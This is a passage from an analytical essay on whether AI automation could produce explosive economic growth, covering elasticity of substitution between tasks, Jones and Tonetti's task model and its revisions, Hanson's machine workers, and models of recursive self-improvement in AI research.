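Past estimates of σ come from economies in which machines did some jobs and people did the rest. Nordhaus argues that full replacement is different. When an aeroplane needs one pilot instead of two, labour productivity doubles, but when it needs none, productivity becomes infinite. This example exaggerates the economic effect, because if pilots account for 5% of the cost of a flight, removing them saves at most 5%. Human labour can stop limiting output only when machines also build and maintain the aircraft and extract the fuel.

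New jobs could keep people necessary. Nordhaus discusses a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which automation takes over old tasks while innovation creates new ones that people do better. He thinks new tasks would not keep people necessary if machines were superintelligent, because the machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared. That may be right, but it assumes superintelligent machines, whose arrival the tests were meant to detect.

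The historical σ describes tools that can't do every job, so it is also the wrong measure if machines can do everything workers do. Suppose that σ between tools and workers is 0.5 and tools earn 30% of income. Ten times as many tools with the same number of workers then raise output by only 37%. But a machine that can do any job is a worker as well as a tool. If the economy builds enough of these machines to have ten times as many workers as well as ten times as many tools, output rises tenfold whatever σ is, as long as the supply of energy and materials grows enough.

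For this reason, a low σ in past data isn't strong evidence against fast growth after full automation. Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. These changes would break the Kaldor facts, long-standing regularities such as steady growth and a stable division of income between labour and capital.

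The historical evidence remains relevant as long as automation is incomplete. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, for example, the tasks still done by people limit output even after machines have taken over most of the others.

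## How tasks that stay slow hold back the whole economy

A single σ between labour and capital treats all machines alike, although a machine may fully replace people in one task and be useless without them in another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) instead divides production into many tasks. It treats AI as the latest form of automation, in which machines have taken over one task after another for more than 200 years.

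### The task model

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) developed this approach and applied it to US data. Their model combines a large, fixed set of tasks into total output, and σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. They assume a σ well below 1, so doing more of one task can't make up for doing too little of another. Within each task, though, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever costs less.

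Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and assembles 10 parts, while a robot costs $40 an hour and assembles 12. The worker is cheaper, at $3.00 a part against $3.33. A better robot that assembles 14 parts an hour for the same $40 would cost $2.86 a part and replace the worker. The old robot would also replace the worker if the wage rose to $35.

Most jobs consist of several tasks, so automating one of them does not necessarily eliminate the job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are more radiologists today and that they earn more, because their work involves more than reading scans.

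A weak link is an essential task that limits output even when every other task is available in infinite amounts. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but as Jones notes, people still have to decide which matrix to invert. When σ is below 1, every task is a potential weak link.

The model excludes entirely new tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat data entry and computer repair as new ways of doing old tasks, just as a farmer can till the soil with a hoe, an ox and plough or a GPS-guided tractor. They do this partly because new tasks would add weak links to their model and could easily lower output.

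### What unlimited software would be worth

Suppose that a group of tasks has a value share of s, and that its output rises g-fold while the output of every other task stays the same. Total output then grows by the factor

((1 − s) + s × g^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

With a σ of 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the formula turns into Amdahl's law. For any σ below 1, the exponent on g is negative, so the term with g shrinks towards zero as g grows. An unlimited supply of these tasks therefore multiplies output by only

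(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2% of US output. With a σ of 0.5, the factor is 1/0.98, so infinitely productive software would make the country about 2% richer. They also consider cognitive work, meaning all the work that a person could do remotely at a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of US output, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work.

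| σ between tasks | Gain from unlimited software | Output with unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 1.1 times as high |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.2 times as high |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.5 times as high |
| 0.75 | 6% | 3.4 times as high |
| 0.9 | 20% | 38 times as high |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

For the same software share, the gain from software is ten times as large at a σ of 0.9 as at 0.5. The claim that infinite software would add only 2% therefore depends as much on σ as on the small size of the industry. The 2% share may also be too low, because it comes from an industry category for publishers, including software publishers, which leaves out programmers who work for banks or hospitals. When the share is small, the gain is roughly proportional to it, so a share of 4% would roughly double the gain.

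Jones and Tonetti's calculation also holds all other tasks constant, although people and machines no longer needed to produce software could move to those tasks. If they were as productive there as the people and machines already at work, the exponent would be 1/(σ − 1) instead. At a σ of 0.3, the gain from unlimited software would then rise from 0.9% to 2.9%, and the gain from unlimited cognitive work from 19% to 78%. The true figures probably lie in between, because few displaced workers could immediately do unfamiliar skilled work, such as a lawyer rewiring a building.

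Under the same formula, a failure can lower output far more than an improvement raises it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites Jones and Tonetti's finding that becoming ten times as productive at tasks worth 1% of output raises output by less than 1%, while becoming a tenth as productive immediately cuts it by 68%. The formula gives these results when σ is 0.2, and the gain is then only 0.25%. If people and machines could move freely to the failing tasks, the loss would shrink to about 6%. Neely gives the example of the airline Delta, whose system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed in November 2026, delaying more than 1,000 flights while crews did the work by hand.

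### Estimates of σ

In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3 rather than estimating it, partly because of studies that measure the elasticity between capital and labour. They cite Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate of around 0.4 to 0.5 from US industry data, another study with values between 0.5 and 0.7, and a literature review that argues for an average of 0.3.

These studies measure the elasticity between capital and labour, which differs from σ, the elasticity between tasks. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If no tasks switch between workers and machines, a σ of 0.3 means the ratio of machines to workers rises by about 3%. But higher wages also make machines cheaper than workers for a few more tasks. If switching those tasks to machines raises the ratio by another 2%, an economist who sees only the totals will measure an elasticity of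 about 0.5. The elasticity between capital and labour is therefore an upper bound on σ, and Young's figure suggests σ is below 0.5.

This reasoning is sound, but its conclusion depends on the estimates it starts from. Nordhaus cited a study that put the elasticity between capital and labour at 1.25, and an upper bound of 1.25 is too high to show that tasks are complements. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between code and the human work that follows it, which is closer to what the model requires but covers only software.

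Jones and Tonetti also point to computing's share of income, which has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000. They consider this exactly what one would expect if σ is below 1. The direction fits, but the fall is much too small for a σ of 0.3 and a fixed set of tasks. By the share formula, a thousandfold drop in the price of computing would have reduced a 4.3% share to about 0.04%. If σ is that low, computers must have kept their share by taking over new tasks. So these data support the model only if automation has also been steady, and they can't determine σ by themselves.

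### How automation raises the ceiling

Weak links limit output less as machines take over more of them. Suppose that people are equally good at all tasks and that the number of tasks they still do falls by half. Twice as many people can then work on each remaining task, and fewer scarce tasks hold output back. The ceiling on output rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − σ)), which is 2.7 when σ is 0.3. In terms of annual growth,

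growth of the ceiling = x/(1 − σ) + growth in people's own productivity

where x is the automation rate, the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year.

Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7% for US business since 1950. With a σ of 0.3, the first term is 2.4% a year, enough to account for all the growth in labour productivity over that period. At this rate, the set of tasks that people do halves about every 40 years. For output per worker to grow by 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold, it would have to halve about every five and a half years. Under the formula, even strong complementarity allows rapid growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough, so the possibility of an economic singularity depends on the speed of automation.

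### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

No official statistics record which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this, an approach they call their "heroic measurement". For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago. They then asked how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals and averaged the answers. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in US business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

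In the model, switching a task from a person to a machine doesn't raise productivity immediately, because firms switch when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. The part of labour's productivity growth that automation doesn't explain was about −0.1% a year, so improvements in machines account for the whole increase in total factor productivity. Machines must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

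To get that lower bound, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people keep. They support this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can often easily do work that people find hard, such as long calculations, but do poorly at things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%, because ever cheaper machines would have kept doing the same tasks. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated 57% of productivity growth in the car industry and 20% in the computer industry. These calculations assume that machines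 would have improved just as fast with no new tasks to take over. Jones and Tonetti admit this need not be true, since companies would presumably have directed their research elsewhere.

The 87% is sensitive to σ and even more sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. It falls to 57% at a σ of 0.1 and rises to 134% at 0.5, meaning productivity would have declined without further automation. If the true automation rate is half of what ChatGPT reported, the advantage of machines over people drops from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and the method no longer shows that much of the growth would have been lost without further automation. An error of this size is possible because a language model may have more information about tasks that changed dramatically than about those that changed little. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the measurement many times, which would show how consistent the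 answers are but not whether they are right.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines more productive, better machines take over more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Research also consists of tasks that machines can take over. But ideas get harder to find, which slows this loop. In their main calibration, each doubling of the stock of ideas makes it eight times as expensive to keep that stock growing at the same rate.

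A number Φ measures the strength of the whole loop, much like the r in the chain from cheap computation to growth. If Φ is below 1, population growth of n leads to long-run income growth of

Φn + Φ²n + Φ³n + … = Φn/(1 − Φ)

When the model continues the pattern of US business since 1950, Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, income growth then approaches 19% a year, just short of Nordhaus's threshold. But it rises extremely slowly, reaching only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant.

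The long-run figure deserves little confidence because it is so sensitive to Φ. A Φ of 0.9 gives growth of 9% a year, 0.98 gives 49%, and 1 or more gives growth without limit. The forecast for this century is more robust, at least within the model. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the distant future, in which machines eventually do everything, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people keep 3% of tasks forever. The resulting paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

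After that, the two scenarios diverge. If people keep some tasks forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. They chose that rate by introspection. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, infinite productivity in 95% of equally important tasks would raise output only 3.6-fold, and any further growth would depend on the other 5%. If machines take over every task, growth explodes.

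In the second simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Φ is then about 2. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060, a finite-time singularity, unless people must always do some essential task. Jones and Tonetti consider this notably slow for such an extreme assumption. The simulation is better read as a thought experiment than a forecast, because its growth starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual US rate.

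### How the numbers moved between drafts

Jones and Tonetti warn in the March draft that the numbers, which had already changed a good deal, may change again. The table compares that draft with their January slides and with the versions that Jones and others described between May and July.

| Version in 2026 | σ | Productivity growth lost without automation after 1950 | Income gain by 2060 if past patterns continue | Growth by 2040 in the fast case |
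|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 134% | 19% | – |
| March | 0.3 | 87% | 13% | nearly 10% |
| May to July | 0.2 | – | 15% | 13% |

Estimates of how much past growth came from automation have also varied. Balsinde's summary of a February talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, gives "around half". According to the abstract from that month, posted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), machines' productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the combined growth of labour productivity and general productivity. The March draft compares it with labour productivity alone and puts the gap at 3 points or more.

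The long-run results changed the most. In the January draft, Φ was 1.4, so growth exploded and incomes became infinite after 178 years. The March draft used a lower σ, so growth in the same scenario settles at 19% a year. Jones and Tonetti published a further version with the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026. Their forecast for the next few decades if past patterns continue has barely changed across these revisions, so it is their firmest result about the future.

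Other economists who doubt an explosion still expect more than this. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, but think 4–5% is a reasonable baseline. Jones accepts that growth might exceed 5% a year once machines have removed almost all the weak links. He has been on leave from Stanford to work for the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay. Anthropic approached him after he had finished the essay.

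### Coey's objections to the model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) replied to the early version of the paper. He thinks it measures past automation well but contains nothing specific to AI, since a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. He also argues that estimates from more than 40 years of data can't reflect what people have learned about AI in the last three to five years.

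His most consequential example is research. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, making new ideas easier to find. If each doubling of the stock of ideas made further growth four times as hard instead of eight, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode even if nothing else changed. That could take a long time, as the 178 years in the January version show. Coey's point therefore undermines the long-run forecast of 19% growth much more than the forecast for 2060.

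Coey also expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas a real company has the most to gain from automating whatever still holds it back. But carmakers had the same incentive to automate their most expensive work in 1970, so the historical rate of 1.7% a year already includes a good deal of directed research. For the rate to rise, AI would have to make such research more successful.

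He also suggests adding digital workers, AI systems that perform tasks as people do and multiply through investment. If they can do every task, no human weak links remain and the model already predicts an explosion. If they can do only cognitive work, the earlier calculation applies, and even an unlimited number of them raises output by 19% to 78% at a σ of 0.3, before research speeds up.

Finally, Jones and Tonetti assume that a computer never makes a person better at the task the person does, although it can make that task more valuable by speeding up other tasks. Coey thinks that many people use AI as a partner instead of a replacement. If such tools made people 3% a year more productive at the last human tasks, and people kept those tasks forever, growth would settle at 3% a year instead of 0.5%, which would be a great improvement but not a singularity. Coey quotes the economists' saying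 that it takes a model to beat a model, and concedes that extensions are easier to suggest than to build.

### Explosive growth with complementary tasks

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents another model, in which production generates data, such as records of phone calls or legal cases, and companies use the data to train AI systems. Better systems then take over more tasks. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, and tasks can be strong complements.

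Complementarity between tasks helps automation spread. When a task is scarce, the economy devotes more resources to it, which produces more data about it and helps machines learn to do it. If tasks replace one another too easily, capital can concentrate on those that already have the most data, and people may go on doing the others forever. Data that helps with several tasks makes this less likely. If every task can benefit from data on every other through some chain of related tasks, machines eventually take over almost all tasks, whatever the value of σ.

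When Farboodi and colleagues also let the economy accumulate capital, growth becomes infinite at a finite date. This holds even if tasks are strongly complementary, additional data brings steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. In Nordhaus's model, growth keeps accelerating only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, that elasticity can stay below 1 at every moment because the set of automated tasks keeps expanding. Eventually, almost all production consists of tasks where machines can fully replace people.

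*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a similar result by Davidson and colleagues, who found that a growth singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. So a σ below 1 can rule out runaway growth only if there are also tasks that machines never take over, or take over too slowly.

An explosion is provably possible under these models' assumptions, but the models don't predict when it would happen. Farboodi and colleagues also find that data alone automates the last tasks very slowly. Without capital accumulation, people's share of tasks falls as a power of time. If the share after t years were 1/t, for instance, it would take ten years to reach 10% and a hundred to reach 1%. People would keep the last tasks because machines, though able to do them, would still cost more.

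### How quickly the last tasks could go

The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey thinks the last human tasks will be automated much sooner. On his blog Bayesian Investor in July 2026, he predicted growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. He attributes nearly all of this disagreement to when capable robots will arrive. He expects machines that can do general physical work as well as a typical person around 2030, and he interprets the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations as implying that such machines will arrive in the 2040s or later.

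Jones and Tonetti name tasks that seem likely to need people for several decades, such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030, AI will surpass people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 can hardly show the effect.

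That is a fair criticism of the data, but the prediction requires automation to proceed far faster than it has in the past. By ChatGPT's measure, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the historical rate, that share would take about 170 years to fall to 1%. At the computer industry's rate, it would take about 70 years. To reach 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year.

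McCluskey's main evidence for such a change is METR's trend in time horizons, which he expects to carry over to physical work. But that trend covers computer tasks, and being able to do a task isn't the same as doing it cheaply across the economy. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles raced in the desert in 2005. However, a robot that could learn almost any job would let machines take over thousands of tasks at once. The gradual automation of the past can't settle whether this will happen.

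McCluskey also claims that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, but this goes too far, because he expects other weak links after 2030, such as energy. Suppose that energy accounts for 5% of spending and its supply stays fixed. At a σ of 0.3, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output only 3.6-fold. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that level in about five years, and to keep up that pace it would need to expand its energy supply almost as fast as its output.

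## What changes when machines use the computation themselves

Most of the objections so far involve a person somewhere in the process: a reader with 16 waking hours, a reviewer who has to approve new code, or a worker who still does the last essential task. Believers in the singularity answer these objections by arguing that the limits people impose would disappear if machines could do everything people do in the economy, including research. Machines would then use the computation themselves, without waiting for human users.

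### Workers that a factory can make

Hanson developed this reply in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, where he calls human time and attention the one permanent shortage in the economy. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and he counts much of the rest as an indirect cost of labour. An invention that improves one small sector can't change growth much, but a machine that replaces human workers would affect nearly everything.

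If factories can build machines that do the work of people, labour can grow as fast as capital, and a shortage of people no longer lowers the return on each new machine.

Suppose a machine worker, with its tools and workspace, costs $100,000 and earns $20,000 a year after electricity and repairs. Owners who reinvest all the earnings increase the number of machine workers by 20% a year. If the cost falls to $50,000 and earnings stay the same, the number grows by 40% a year. Both rates assume that supplies of energy, land and materials grow as fast as the number of machines. Otherwise the machines compete for them and each one earns less.

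Hanson gives three reasons to expect very fast growth. Factories can make a machine worker much faster than people can raise and educate a child, which he thinks could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. Computing also gets cheaper much faster than the economy grows, so workers made of computers would too. And a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster.

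Hanson bases his estimate of the jump's size on the shifts to farming and to industry, which made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. He writes that a similar jump would make the world economy double in a week to a month. But output now doubles in about 15 years, so his figures imply three weeks to three months. Either way, two past transitions are a very small sample for predicting another.

Machines have replaced workers for centuries without setting off such growth. Hanson explains this by picturing tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground and a rising sea covering those that machines do better. So far the sea has climbed a slope, so machines have taken over tasks gradually. If many jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small further rise would flood them all at once. He expects a plateau because he thinks the first machines to do these jobs will probably be emulations, computer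 copies of human brains, which would be about as good as people at most tasks. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands or less.

The abilities of 2026 language models are much less even. The models beat people at some research problems that take a person 8 to 40 hours, yet often fail at complex debugging. With machines like these, abilities may keep improving unevenly across tasks, and growth may speed up gradually.

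If machines take over every task, Hanson expects wages to fall so far that most people couldn't live on them. But owners of land and of businesses that build or run machines would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy.

### The loop in AI research

AI research is the best place to test the reply because it has the shortest feedback loop, in which better software can help write the next software without new factories or customers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this loop produces self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up through its own results while human labour and computing hardware stay fixed.

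They measure algorithms by efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same performance with half the training computation. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026.

Today's algorithms affect the discovery of new ones along two paths. Directly, existing knowledge can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. Indirectly, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems contribute more to research. The strength of the whole loop is

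total = d + m × q

where d is the percentage by which the pace of discovery changes directly when efficiency rises by 1%, m is the percentage by which that 1% makes AI more capable, and q is the percentage by which 1% more capable AI speeds up discovery. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it gradually slows.

Suppose d is 0.5 and m is 0.8. If q is 1, the total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3. If q is 0.4, the total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes a year.

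| Total | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 1 year | 1.6 years | 3.1 years | 18.7 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 1 year | 5 months | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |

With a total of 1.3, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If that continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 5.3 years, which would be a finite-time singularity. With a total of 0.82, efficiency still rises a thousandfold, but each doubling takes 13% longer than the one before.

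The total can be below 1 even once machines can design better machines, because later designs may be harder. Good, by contrast, wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow at that point. Economists have found that d is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software have found the same. Whether AI progress accelerates by itself therefore depends on the path through more capable AI.

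A total above 1 may also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computation, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary rise a growth spurt and think AI will very likely help with some parts of training more than others.

### Fifteen per cent per point

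To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. If so, 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which Epoch AI's data suggest is about enough to gain one point on the index. So if one more point raises research productivity by at least 15%, that increase is enough to produce the next point, and acceleration sustains itself.

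Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, a gain of 9% per point compounds to about that fourfold increase, while 15% per point would compound to more than a ninefold increase.

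The 9% is probably too high for the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, since it comes from the staff's own judgement. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% per point. Research also speeds up less than engineers' productivity rises, because it needs computing for experiments as well as labour.

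But the recent gain per point can be higher than the average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. In one of the estimates they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithmic efficiency isn't, the threshold is higher than 15%. The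 calculation shows which numbers matter, but they are too uncertain to determine which side of the threshold AI research is on.

### Limits that remain without people

Machine researchers would still need to run experiments. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to training models for release. A thousand additional machine researchers would have to share the same chips.

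In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour. In their main model the two are strong substitutes, so more research labour can make up for scarce computing. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing amount of computing that frontier experiments need, the elasticity is close to zero, so more research labour achieves almost nothing without more computing. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

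Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If labour has the same share of research costs, the earlier figures for unlimited cognitive work apply here too, and unlimited free researchers would raise research output by only half at an elasticity of 0.5.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. This reply is strong if small experiments are informative, but much weaker if researchers can learn whether an idea works only by training a model with as much computation as the best models use.

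Past progress in algorithms may have depended on growing hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of model with and without individual innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest scale. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose benefit depends on scale. Innovations that help models of any size contributed only the remaining factor of about 2.6. With fixed hardware, algorithms might therefore improve much more slowly than they have so far.

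Cunningham and colleagues offer another interpretation, that researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected more chips every year. If hardware were fixed, researchers or the machines replacing them might look for different methods and find them. Nobody has tested this at the largest laboratories, because their hardware has never stopped growing.

Data could also run short. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web text. Filtering seems to bring a one-time gain, but the practice problems used in later training are easier to expand, and AI could help design them. Contrary to Millidge's view, Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of 231 language models for the claim that most new algorithms let developers get more out of the same data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow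 the superintelligence race* suggests that a data shortage might be a good thing because it would slow the race.

A short burst of better software can run in existing data centres, but a longer acceleration would probably need more power and chips. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that limits on power, cooling and bandwidth can rule out runaway improvement if they hold improvement below a certain rate. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers it unlikely that energy or chips will stall progress, partly because the curves have not flattened so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since growth that will eventually level off can look exponential early on.

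Ideas can get harder to find even when the researchers are machines. For example, researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, so nobody can make those discoveries again. In a debate with Dvorsky, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam cited drug development as a field that has slowed exponentially while computers improved.

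An experiment by METR suggests how this could limit AI agents doing research. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It estimated from interviews with human contributors that people achieve a 1% speed-up for about $2,500 of labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, seemingly because they had used up the easy ideas. These results come from a single run on one problem, and a better model might get considerably further.

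### A shrinking share of human tasks

Until machines can do all of the research, the tasks that still need people can limit its pace. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the task model from the previous section to AI research. The simplest growth models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. In his model, machines can do only some research tasks, and no amount of computation makes up for the tasks they can't do.

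Progress therefore has to come in two forms, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, while improving only capability spreads the same computation over more tasks. For example, with efficiency unchanged, a laboratory that has 1,000 human researchers and enough computation to do the work of 1,000 more can't exceed the output of 2,000 people, however many tasks its machines learn.

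Even with unlimited computation, the tasks that humans still do set a ceiling on research output. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the ceiling rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − σ)) each time the human share of tasks halves. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, which makes the factor about six. Research can keep accelerating without machines taking over every task, but only if the human share shrinks fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

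There is no public list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much the work left to people shrinks. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Three doublings would then leave about 6% of it to people. The assumption about length is very strong, because a short task can still be hard to automate. For example, an expert may take only an hour to choose between two projects but rely on years of experience to do it.

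On these assumptions, the human share shrinks more than fast enough. Each doubling of cumulative research raises the human ceiling about 11-fold, and only a twofold rise is needed. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, only slightly more than the required twofold.

Tadepalli varied the inputs within plausible ranges in 200,000 simulations.

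| Which condition holds | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% depends on ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. Estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. The price of running open models of a fixed quality suggests that efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year. Gundlach estimates that improvements that don't depend on scale contribute only about 9% a year, a rate at which self-sustaining acceleration would be impossible in this model.

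The model also leaves out important factors. It doesn't include experimental computing, which could prevent an acceleration even when both conditions hold, or the possibility that machines become much better than any person at choosing research directions, which could bring an acceleration sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues' lower estimate is compatible with Tadepalli's. They ask whether the loop has recently been strong enough to sustain itself, while he asks whether it would be in the long run, once people do only a very small share of the tasks. AI research could fall short of that condition today and still meet it later.

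### What the laboratories report

AI companies can observe this process directly, and some have begun to publish figures. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a person in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

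Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. It sorted the work into 378 categories and weighted each by staff time, but it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees.

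The index measures who does the work, not how fast AI improves. If the tasks that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people still have to supervise it.

The index allows a rough check on Tadepalli's method. His estimate from time horizons implies that the work left to people shrinks by more than 90% a year. In the index, the share that Claude doesn't lead fell from over 99% to 74% in six months, a pace of about 44% a year. In his model, that slower pace would lower the return on capability from about 3.5 to 0.8, below the threshold of 1. Six months of self-reported data aren't conclusive, especially since companies take time to hand over tasks AI can already do. But they are a reason to doubt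 that the return on capability is as far above the threshold as the time horizons suggest.

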